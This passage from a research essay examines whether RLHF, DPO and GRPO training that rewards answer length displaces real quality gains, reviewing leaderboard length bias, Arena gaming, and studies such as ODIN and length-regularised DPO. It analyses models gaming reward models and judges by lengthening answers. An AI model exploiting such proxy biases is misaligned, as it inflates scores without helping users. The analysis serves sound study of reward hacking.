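Scale AI also controls for loading time, because users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. It suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. They may sometimes be right, because a model that reasons before answering does take longer. With loading time as the only control, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. The control could have removed both the effect of a superficial preference for slower answers and any improvement that came from reasoning.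 Controlling for length raises the same problem, and Scale AI warns that its analysis may omit confounders.

The effect of length also depends on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site now called Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it used extra regression terms to correct other biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation. Arena's *FAQ* still lists style control as one use of such terms.

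Since June 2026, Arena has also had a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools. It uses signals such as whether people download the resulting files or express disapproval, rather than votes alone. These signals are harder to influence with a few extra paragraphs, but they can also be flawed. Until September, one score rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user had pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge, including those that needed no correction.

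### Did developers respond to the measure?

Leaderboards also give model developers incentives. Raw AlpacaEval was cheap to run and rewarded length, so a developer in the position of the agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would be tempted to work on length and neglect whatever the judge measured poorly.

Dubois and colleagues found that proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained from the correction. The June GPT-4 rose 20 places. They report that the biggest losses of rank were among open models trained with RLHF, and suggest that such models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. Three of the leading open models on the March 2024 leaderboard show the pattern:

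| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |

All three beat Claude 3 Opus on the raw measure but trail it by about ten points or more on the length-controlled one. Drops in rank are a less reliable guide than win rates. Guanaco-13B, near the bottom of the table, dropped 12 places when its win rate fell by half a point.

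This is weak evidence about the developers' intentions. Preference training tends to lengthen answers, so a team that had never looked at AlpacaEval could have produced the same result. To show that developers were responding to the leaderboard, we would need to know that they chose models with longer answers because of their scores, or that answers became shorter again once the length-controlled ranking replaced the raw one.

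There is more direct evidence that developers have targeted Chatbot Arena, though not specifically with length. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised for human preference. They then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and updated their policies.

The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on larger amounts of Arena data. Its performance in the Arena ranking improved, though its results on outside benchmarks could get slightly worse. The multitask theory predicts this pattern of a gain on the rewarded measure and a loss elsewhere when tasks compete for a shared resource. But a model can also get worse on other tests because it has fitted the Arena's prompts too closely, which needn't involve such competition.

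### Would a controlled win rate reveal displaced effort?

A developer could train two copies of a model, changing only whether the reward includes length, and compare their controlled win rates. In the normal model from the earlier worked example, whether this comparison reveals a loss of quality depends on how the loss came about.

Let training raise average quality by Δ_q and average length by Δ_l compared with the baseline, with both features having variance 1 and correlation ρ. The judge's log-odds are the difference in quality plus c times the difference in length, where c is the judge's taste for length itself. For simplicity, let the regression use length directly instead of its tanh. It will find a slope of ρ + c, because longer answers are on average better by ρ and the judge adds c. Removing the length term leaves

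Δ_q + cΔ_l − (ρ + c)Δ_l = Δ_q − ρΔ_l = r_q(1 − ρ²)/β,

where r_q is the reward's weight on quality and β is the weight on the KL penalty.

The judge's taste c cancels out, as it should, but so does the reward's weight on length. If β stays the same, the controlled measure is the same for both copies, regardless of how rewarding length affected quality. The table uses the earlier weights of 1 for quality and 3 for length, with β = 1.

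| Correlation | True quality gain, length rewarded | True quality gain, length unrewarded | Controlled gain, either copy | Controlled gain, length unrewarded, same KL as the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.61 |

In the bottom row, rewarding length cuts the quality gain by nine tenths, yet the controlled measure is 0.91 with or without that reward. The correction removes everything that length predicts, including this harm. In the top row, the correction hides an improvement for the same reason.

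The last column covers the other route to diversion, a fixed KL budget. In this case, the loss does appear in the controlled win rate. If the copy without a length reward had a higher controlled win rate, and nothing else about the reward had changed, that would be some evidence that a budget was binding. Equal rates would not rule out diversion, because length and quality could still be substitutes.

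A single training run provides even less evidence. If the length-controlled win rate rises during training, the answers have probably improved in ways that length doesn't predict, but they might have improved more under a different reward.

Catching both kinds of diversion therefore still requires a separate measure of content. More judging by language models may not adequately replace it. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that such judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well preference training has worked.

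## Does lengthening crowd out other improvements during training?

A length-controlled win rate corrects a judge's verdicts for length. Singhal and colleagues similarly corrected the reward to find out how much of PPO's gain came from longer answers alone.

### Non-length reward gain

They sorted the answers of the starting model and the trained model into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it held from both models. The result is the non-length reward gain. Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each model:

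| Length in tokens | Answers before | Answers after | Mean reward before | Mean reward after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The overall average reward rises from −0.25 to 0.30, a gain of 0.55. The non-length gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0)/200 = 0.10, or 18% of the total. The rest comes mainly from answers moving into longer buckets, where rewards were already higher.

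The real results differed widely between the three datasets:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share, KL weight tripled | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the trained model's answers were so much longer than the original model's that few buckets held many answers from both. The estimates therefore depend on unusual answers, such as the trained model's shortest. Singhal and colleagues added the runs with a tripled KL weight because their answers on WebGPT stayed closer to the original lengths.

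The measure also doesn't capture quality that the reward model can't detect. If longer answers score higher because they contain more information, comparing answers of equal length removes the reward for that information too.

A low share doesn't show displacement either. In the normal model from the earlier worked example, the non-length gain is r_q²(1 − ρ²)/β, which doesn't depend on the weight on length. With weights of 1 for quality and 3 for length and β = 1, the share is 10% when the correlation ρ is zero and 11% when it is −0.3. Yet rewarding length leaves the quality gain at 1 in the first case and cuts it from 1 to 0.1 in the second. So we can conclude from WebGPT's 2% that the reward rose mostly through length, but not whether content would have improved more if length had not been rewarded.

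### Did effort move on Stack?

Stack's larger share can be read as a multitask effect. The starting model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit, and PPO raised the average to that limit. Once answers could grow no longer, the policy could raise its reward only by changing something else. Singhal and colleagues mention the limit as a likely reason for the larger share, but add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

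However, a cap on length raises the non-length share even when no effort moves from length to other improvements. Suppose that in the normal example, with zero correlation, a cap stops length after a rise of 1 instead of 3. Quality still rises by 1, but the reward from length falls from 9 to 3, so the non-length share goes from 10% to 25%. To show that effort had moved, an experimenter would have to lower the cap on one dataset and find that the non-length gain itself increased. Singhal and colleagues did not vary the cap in this way.

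WebGPT offers a rough check. PPO training capped answers at 156 tokens, but the trained model's answers averaged 230 tokens when evaluation allowed up to 256. Most answers were therefore probably hitting the training limit by the end of training, much as on Stack, yet the non-length share was only 2%. On RLCD, which had the same training limit, the trained model's answers averaged 94 tokens and the non-length share was 27%.

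The shares fit better with differences between the reward models. Reward correlated most closely with length on WebGPT, less on RLCD and least on Stack, and the non-length share rises in the same order. Three datasets can't settle the question, but a reward model that responded to more than length would explain Stack's result without any shift of effort.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

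R*(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length and falls evenly as answers get longer or shorter. The target is 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The table gives the average length of the resulting answers and how often simulated judges preferred them to the starting model's, over 500 prompts per dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
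| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 comparisons, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The length-only reward therefore did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets, although it contained no information about what makes an answer good.

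On Stack, picking the longest of eight samples did about as well as using the learned reward. More than half of the learned reward's gain there was unrelated to length, but that part brought no advantage the judges could detect. If effort did move to other features once answers reached the limit, the judges don't seem to have valued those features.

On WebGPT and RLCD, training on length beat picking the longest sample, even though the trained model's answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive or garbled text is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it and pushes the policy toward more natural ways of writing at length, such as adding description. The runs without the penalty support this explanation, since their answers were much longer and their win rates on these two datasets did not differ significantly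 from 50%.

The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight samples is also an ordinary answer from the starting model. If the reward depends only on length, the exact solution to the training problem changes how often each length occurs, but not the mix of answers at any given length. PPO must have changed something else. Perhaps the longest of eight answers often rambles, while training teaches the policy a general habit, such as explaining its reasons.

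The judges are another uncertainty. Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators with several older OpenAI models, and warn that it may favour length. The longest samples did poorly on WebGPT and RLCD, which suggests that length alone wasn't enough to get a good rating. The judges may still have rated answers higher for looking thorough, whether or not they were accurate.

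If a policy trained on length alone does as well as one trained on the learned reward, the learned reward probably did little to improve content, at least in ways these judges noticed. In that case, there was little improvement for length to displace, which weakens the diversion account.

### A stronger KL penalty

Tripling the KL weight, as described earlier, curbed the growth in length on WebGPT but hardly affected it on the other two datasets. Larger weights interfered with training. The judges compared the resulting models with standard PPO:

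| Win rate against standard PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| PPO, KL weight tripled | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| PPO, rescaled reward | 49% | 46% | 41% |

With the tripled weight, the policy lost more than half of its advantage over the starting model on every dataset. On RLCD, its answers were about as long as standard PPO's (97 tokens versus 94) but won only 43% of comparisons, so something other than length must have contributed to standard PPO's success there.

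The last row comes from runs in which Singhal and colleagues subtracted a running average from the reward and divided the result by a running standard deviation. On WebGPT, the judges liked the resulting 128-token answers about as much as standard PPO's 230-token answers. The extra hundred tokens had raised the reward without making the judges like the answers more.

Strengthening the KL penalty can't test whether length and content compete for KL, because it leaves less for both. Under the exact solution, tripling the penalty's weight would cut every feature's shift to a third and leave the non-length share unchanged. In practice, that share rose on WebGPT, rose slightly on Stack and fell on RLCD, which suggests that a tighter KL limit doesn't generally favour length.

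### Wasted or displaced?

These experiments give good reason to think that much of the added length was wasted, particularly on WebGPT. They don't show that it displaced other improvements, because quality might not have improved even if length had not been rewarded.

A sample answer from WebGPT shows why an answer's length alone can't settle this question. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then went through the other options at length and gave a muddled account of how the magnet works. The answer contains an improvement and a good deal of padding, and we can't tell from it whether the padding crowded out further improvement.

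Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs can't show whether lengthening crowds out other improvements, because none of them removes the reward for length while keeping the information about content the same. The length-only reward removes the information about content, and the stronger penalty changes the total amount of optimisation.

### A closer comparison under GRPO

Li and colleagues come nearer to it. They trained each of their two Qwen3 models a second time with the same reward model, prompts and KL weight, but multiplied each answer's reward by

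1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

This method is called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. For chat, α was set to 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length from the average cut its reward by only about 0.13%.

| Model | Training | Tokens, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens, Arena-Hard-Auto | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 737 | 40.1 | 1,139 | 66.6 |
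| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 1,993 | 33.9 | 2,374 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 859 | 44.1 | 1,377 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 778 | 50.2 | 1,171 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 1,670 | 53.5 | 2,343 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 765 | 55.8 | 1,178 | 92.8 |

The smaller model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was about ten points higher with rescaling. On Arena-Hard-Auto, where Li and colleagues did not correct for length, the two versions tied, although one wrote much longer answers. For the larger model, the two versions differed by only about two points on each test. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a gap that small there could be chance.

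Such a tiny penalty had a surprisingly large effect, probably because Li and colleagues passed the reward through a sigmoid, which flattens out near 1. Once most answers to a prompt score well above a reference answer, their rewards are nearly equal. GRPO then divides by the small remaining standard deviation, so even a difference of 0.1 per cent can determine which answers the training reinforces. This is also consistent with how length under GR³ grew early in training and later shrank. In the plain GRPO run, much of the late growth in length may have added almost no reward.

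The reward model's information about content was the same in both runs, which a test of diversion requires. By the earlier calculation, changing the reward for length should not affect the controlled win rate if β is fixed and nothing else limits training. The ten-point gap therefore suggests that something else limited training, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an obvious candidate.

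Li and colleagues propose another scarce resource, the learning signal. They argue that a long answer spreads this signal over many tokens that contribute little, so the decisive tokens receive less of it. But their stated objective sums over the tokens in each answer without dividing by its length. A decisive token therefore carries as much weight in a long answer as in a short one, although it makes up a smaller share of the total update. Li and colleagues support their explanation with example answers but don't measure the signal.

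A simpler explanation for the smaller model's drop from 40.1 to 33.9 may be that the judge penalized its answers for having become nearly three times as long. The rescaled version would then win because its answers were less tedious, even if their content were no better. Ruling this out would require counting facts or errors in both sets of answers.

### Does accuracy fall as answers lengthen?

Longer answers tend to contain a larger share of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) measured the accuracy of biographies that a model wrote at different lengths. The share of correct claims was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the longest biographies contained almost five times as many correct claims as the shortest, and more than eight times as many false ones. Whether the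 longer biographies are better depends on how much harm a false claim does.

The experiment changed the prompt and involved no training. When training rewards facts directly, length and accuracy can rise together. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a training run in which answers grew from about 100 tokens to 700. The reward for factual precision rose from 0.88 to nearly 0.98, and the reward for covering the relevant facts rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. Training optimised these rewards directly, so the gains may overstate the real improvement, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that length must crowd out accuracy.

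Training for accuracy can also make answers shorter. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the preference pairs for DPO favoured answers with a higher share of correct claims. Such answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and training on them can make the model's answers much shorter. The researchers therefore paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Length and quality may be substitutes if quality means the share of claims that are true, and complements if it means the number of relevant facts covered.

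Ordinary preference training often reduces factual accuracy. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, trained seven open models with standard DPO. The share of answers with noticeable factual errors, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, rose by 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points in five models and fell by 3.2 and 12.2 points in the other two. The researchers blame preference labels that favour fluent, confident answers over correct ones.

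Relabelling the pairs so that a false answer never beat a true one, and giving extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality, led all seven models to make fewer errors than they did with standard DPO. The models were therefore capable of more accurate answers. But the relabelling gave them new information about facts, so the improvement doesn't show that standard DPO had diverted effort away from accuracy. To link the errors to length, we would also need to know whether the models that became less accurate were the ones whose answers grew longer.

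An older study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), found lower accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after both PPO and DPO. Most of the decline came from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded them. When Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO without a length penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level, though answers had little room to get longer.

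### Evidence from reasoning problems

Accuracy is easier to measure on problems with a definite answer, and wrong answers to these problems are usually longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on a set of maths problems, one small reasoning model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds the same pattern across six datasets, even among answers well below the maximum length. Hard problems probably produce both long attempts and mistakes, so neither result shows that lengthening a model's answers makes them less accurate.

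Average answer length can increase without accuracy falling. In a GRPO run described in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), incorrect answers grew longer while correct ones stayed about the same length, and the number of correct answers kept rising. *Logic-RL* (2025) compares a training run in which answers lengthened with no gain in accuracy to one in which they became slightly shorter while accuracy improved. The two runs differed in more than length, so the model may simply have learned little in the first.

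*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more direct experiment, which added several kinds of encouragement for length to the training of a reasoning model. All of them lengthened the model's answers, and all but one clearly hurt its accuracy. The model finished fewer of its answers, so more questions went unsolved. This is displacement in a fairly literal sense, because the extra reasoning used tokens that the model needed to reach a conclusion. The finding applies when answers press against a maximum length, and is little evidence about chat answers that end well before it.

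Even a real fall in accuracy may not mean that the model has lost ability. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares policies whose training differed only in how it controlled length. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate length, then levelled off or declined. But the share of problems on which a model's most frequent answer was correct kept rising with length, even where average accuracy fell. The policies with longer answers had become better at finding the right answer but gave it less consistently.

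### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

Almost none of these studies compares policies that have moved equally far from their starting points, so any difference in quality could partly reflect how far each policy moved. Li and colleagues report the weight on the KL penalty but not the resulting divergence. The same problem arises with DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that standard DPO doubled the length of answers, while a version that discouraged length stayed closer to the starting model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better results than standard DPO with answers 10–40% shorter.

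An exception is Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with and without a length correction, and plotted its win rate over human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, against KL divergence. At small KL budgets, the length-corrected model did worse than the standard one. When they adjusted the win rates for length, the length-corrected model did better.

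The diversion account predicts that at equal KL, the policy that lengthens its answers more will improve their content less. The adjusted win rates fit this prediction and the unadjusted ones don't. If GPT-4 favors longer summaries regardless of quality, the adjusted figures are more reliable. But a longer summary can also include more of the original post, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. Counting the important points in each summary would have helped decide between these readings.

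Rafailov and colleagues also examined how closely the change in an answer's log-probability during training followed its length. The relationship was strongest in their smallest model, and at every model size it was stronger when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited budget relies more on simple features, much as a worker who is short of time does the easiest paid task first. The normal model doesn't predict this, because its mix of features is the same at every budget. Length may therefore be quicker to learn in a way that the model leaves out. But the policies that relied most on length may not yet have learned anything else, and the result doesn't show what they would have learned if length had not been rewarded.

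## What happens to quality when length is taken out of the reward?

If length draws effort away from content, content should improve once training no longer rewards length. Several groups have tried a version of this experiment by changing the reward model, the preference data or the training objective. Their policies usually wrote shorter answers, and judges often liked these at least as much as the longer ones. But any gain may come from a training signal with better information about content, rather than from effort no longer spent on length.

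### A reward model with two heads

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers called features, and then a final linear layer called a head combines the features into one score. ODIN puts two heads on the same features. One head, with weights W_Q, produces a quality score r_Q, and the other, with weights W_L, produces a length score r_L.

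Three losses train the heads together. The first is the usual ranking loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

−log σ(r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺) − r_Q(x, y⁻) − r_L(x, y⁻))

The sum still has to explain the judges' choices, including any tendency to pick longer answers. But this loss doesn't determine which head learns what, because any split with the same sum does equally well. The second loss does that:

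|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the answer's length in tokens and ρ is the correlation across a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q does not correlate with it at all. The third loss, |W_Q W_Lᵀ|, is zero when the two sets of weights are orthogonal, so it pushes the heads to use different aspects of the features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would keep the last two losses low, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

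They trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The table compares that model with an ordinary reward model on held-out pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
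| Accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The quality head is almost as accurate as the ordinary model, although the human judges preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the quality head makes better use of content. This conclusion calls for some caution, because the last two rows imply that the quality head picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the judges.

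A score can have no overall correlation with length and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, if prompts with long answers get lower scores in general. Each batch mixes prompts, so the correlation loss doesn't prevent this, and some of the reward for length probably remained.

### Should removing length help?

In the earlier example of noisy quality readings, the reward model's weight on length was the best one for predicting quality from the evidence, so removing it must make the score a worse guide to quality. The table shows the score's correlation with true quality when length and quality are correlated at 0.3. For a given KL divergence, the rise in quality is proportional to the score's correlation with true quality.

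| Noise s² | Weight on length | Full score | Weight on length set to zero | Score made uncorrelated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 (the best weight) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.27 (the best weight) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 (far too high) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

ODIN's second loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and length toward zero (the last column), which is stricter than setting the weight on length to zero. If better answers are somewhat longer, an accurate quality score will correlate with length, so forcing that correlation to zero amounts to a small penalty on long answers.

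So at a given KL, removing length from the reward improves quality only if the reward model had overweighted length as a sign of quality. If the KL penalty is fixed instead, the earlier worked example predicts an improvement only if longer answers tend to be worse.

### Policies trained on the quality head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO and with ReMax. ReMax is a simpler method that replaces PPO's helper network with the reward of the answer the policy writes when it always chooses the likeliest next token. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. The result is a win score:

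50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts

A policy as good as the original Vicuna gets a win score of 50. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best win scores at each average length. Vicuna's answers averaged 220 tokens. At 210 tokens and above, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, under both PPO and ReMax.

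The search over baselines was larger. It covered reward clipping, which ignores any reward beyond a set threshold, and a length penalty, which subtracts α·L from the reward. Clipping helped at some thresholds but needed careful tuning.

The length penalty is the more informative comparison because it lowers only the reward for length and leaves the reward model's information about content unchanged. It raised the win score at a given length, as we would expect if it had freed effort that was going into length. But these comparisons hold length constant, not KL divergence. A penalised policy can move further from the reference policy before its answers reach a given length, so the gain may come from that extra movement instead of from freed effort.

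ODIN did even better than the length penalty, although both methods reduce the reward for length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalty can remove only a linear relation with length, while ODIN also removed the rank correlation. ODIN's reward model was also trained differently and may have become better at judging content, so some of ODIN's advantage probably comes from a better reward.

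Human raters, like GPT-4, preferred ODIN's answers. Eight college students compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, using 60 prompts in each group. The researchers matched the policies for length at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The students favored ODIN at all three lengths, by a wider margin at the longer ones. This is good evidence that ODIN changed more than the length of the answers.

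On standard benchmarks, any change in ability was small. At matched lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens, ODIN's policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on TruthfulQA than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on DROP, a reading test. The paper states that ODIN could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary reward model's policy scored higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (37.55 to 37.10), and on MMLU, a test of knowledge (49.96 to 49.87). These results give little sign that rewarding length had reduced the model's knowledge or reasoning, though training on chat prompts wasn't meant to improve either.

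A win score can reflect both brevity and accuracy. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy corrects the sum in 18 tokens, while a PPO policy with a length penalty makes the same correction in 69, most of them pleasantries. When asked about a LaTeX command for tables, the ODIN policy correctly explains in 96 tokens that it creates a cell spanning several lines, while a ReMax policy with the ordinary reward spends 285 tokens on a wrong explanation.

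### Rebalanced preference data

Another approach changes the data and leaves the reward model's design alone. Singhal and colleagues grouped the answer pairs in their three datasets by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. They then dropped pairs from each group until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

They also tried adding random pairs, equal to 25% of the original data. In each pair, a rejected answer to the right prompt is labeled better than a preferred answer to a different prompt. This teaches the reward model that an answer has to address the question. It probably also weakens the link between reward and length, because the preferred answers, which tend to be longer, are labeled worse in these pairs.

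| Dataset | Preference data | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Tokens after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Random pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | Original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
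| RLCD | Random pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | none reported | none reported |
| WebGPT | Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |

Balanced Stack gives the diversion account its most favourable result. Its answers were shorter than the starting model's 203 tokens, yet the simulated judges preferred them to standard PPO's much longer ones. The reward model had also become less accurate overall, so better information from it isn't an obvious explanation for that preference. But some of the accuracy must have been lost because the reward model could no longer use length as a clue, and it isn't clear from the figures whether the model had become better or worse at judging content.

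Another possible explanation for the 57% is that the judges preferred answers that weren't cut off. Standard PPO's answers on Stack hit the 256-token limit, and some of the samples Singhal and colleagues print end mid-sentence.

With the random pairs, the policy won 58% of comparisons while its answers stayed at 256 tokens. Its reward model was more accurate than the original, so a less noisy reward is the natural explanation. If a less noisy reward can produce a gain of this size without shortening answers, the similar gain from balancing is weak evidence that removing length from the reward freed effort for quality.

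On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between reward and length, so it didn't really remove length from the reward. The instructions used to generate RLCD's better and worse replies may have given them other traits that correlate with length. The reward model's accuracy fell by seven points, which could explain the lower win rate.

The balanced WebGPT reward model did little better than guessing. Lack of data can't be the main reason. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the original pairs, so balancing could have kept up to 89% of them. More likely, much of the model's accuracy had come from length, and little remained for a policy to learn from. On Stack, the reward model still got 61.9% of pairs right without length, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that it had other easy features to learn.

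Removing length from the reward seems to improve quality when the preference data still contain a usable signal about content. Multitask theory predicts this, since an agent won't move effort to a task that isn't rewarded. Proxy gaming predicts it too, because a policy can't learn to produce better content without some reward for it.

Singhal and colleagues also subtracted a length penalty from the original reward, which comes closer to changing only the reward for length. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then did not rise during training. On RLCD, the answers averaged 72 tokens and won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, so content quality didn't recover there, at least not enough for the judges to prefer these answers. However, the penalty was steep and may have outweighed the reward for useful detail.

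### Length regularisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to modify. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* therefore subtracts α|y| from the reward in the training objective, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The exact solution is now proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp[(R(x, y) − α|y|)/β]. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

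The prompt term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers, which leaves the loss

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)).

The last term serves the same purpose as ODIN's length head, except that the developer chooses its weight. The policy learns less from a pair when the preferred answer is longer, because this term already accounts for part of the preference, and more when the preferred answer is shorter.

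In a simple linear case, this change makes answers shorter without improving their content. Suppose the expression inside σ is a·Δq + b·Δl, where Δq and Δl are the differences in quality and length between the two answers. Standard DPO fits a and b to the data. With the extra term α·Δl, the best value of a stays the same and the best value of b falls by α. Any improvement in content would have to come from something the linear case leaves out, perhaps that a network learns length first and then has trouble learning anything else.

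The paper tested the method on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. At the same β, regularisation made answers much shorter. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is roughly what the linear case predicts, though GPT-4's bias towards longer answers may have hidden some improvement.

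In the paper's equal-length comparison, the gains look much larger, close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. But the regularised models in this comparison had a weaker KL penalty and had moved significantly further from the reference policy. They may have won because of that extra movement, whether or not training for length had previously diverted optimisation from quality.

The course of training on the dialogues is better evidence for diversion. Within the first tenth of an epoch, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its highest win rate. After that, only length and KL kept rising. The regularised run hardly lengthened its answers at first, and its win rate improved steadily. After two epochs, it had a higher win rate than standard DPO, with less than 40% of the KL and almost half the length.

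Both runs used the same preference data, so new information can't explain the difference. The paper suggests that standard DPO quickly exploited length and failed to learn more complex features. That would be diversion, and the scarce resource would be the training signal left in the pairs once the model can predict many of the preferences from length. Over-optimisation may also explain the difference, since standard DPO had moved much further from the reference policy and wrote answers far longer than those in its training data. Comparing the runs at equal KL throughout training would help distinguish the two explanations.

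*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* draws the stronger conclusion that earlier algorithms had emphasised length at the expense of quality. It changes how DPO computes an answer's likelihood, to remove the influence of length, and reports that reasoning improved most clearly. As with ODIN, the new objective may have captured the preferences more accurately as well as reducing the bias towards length.

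### Length control in open-ended training

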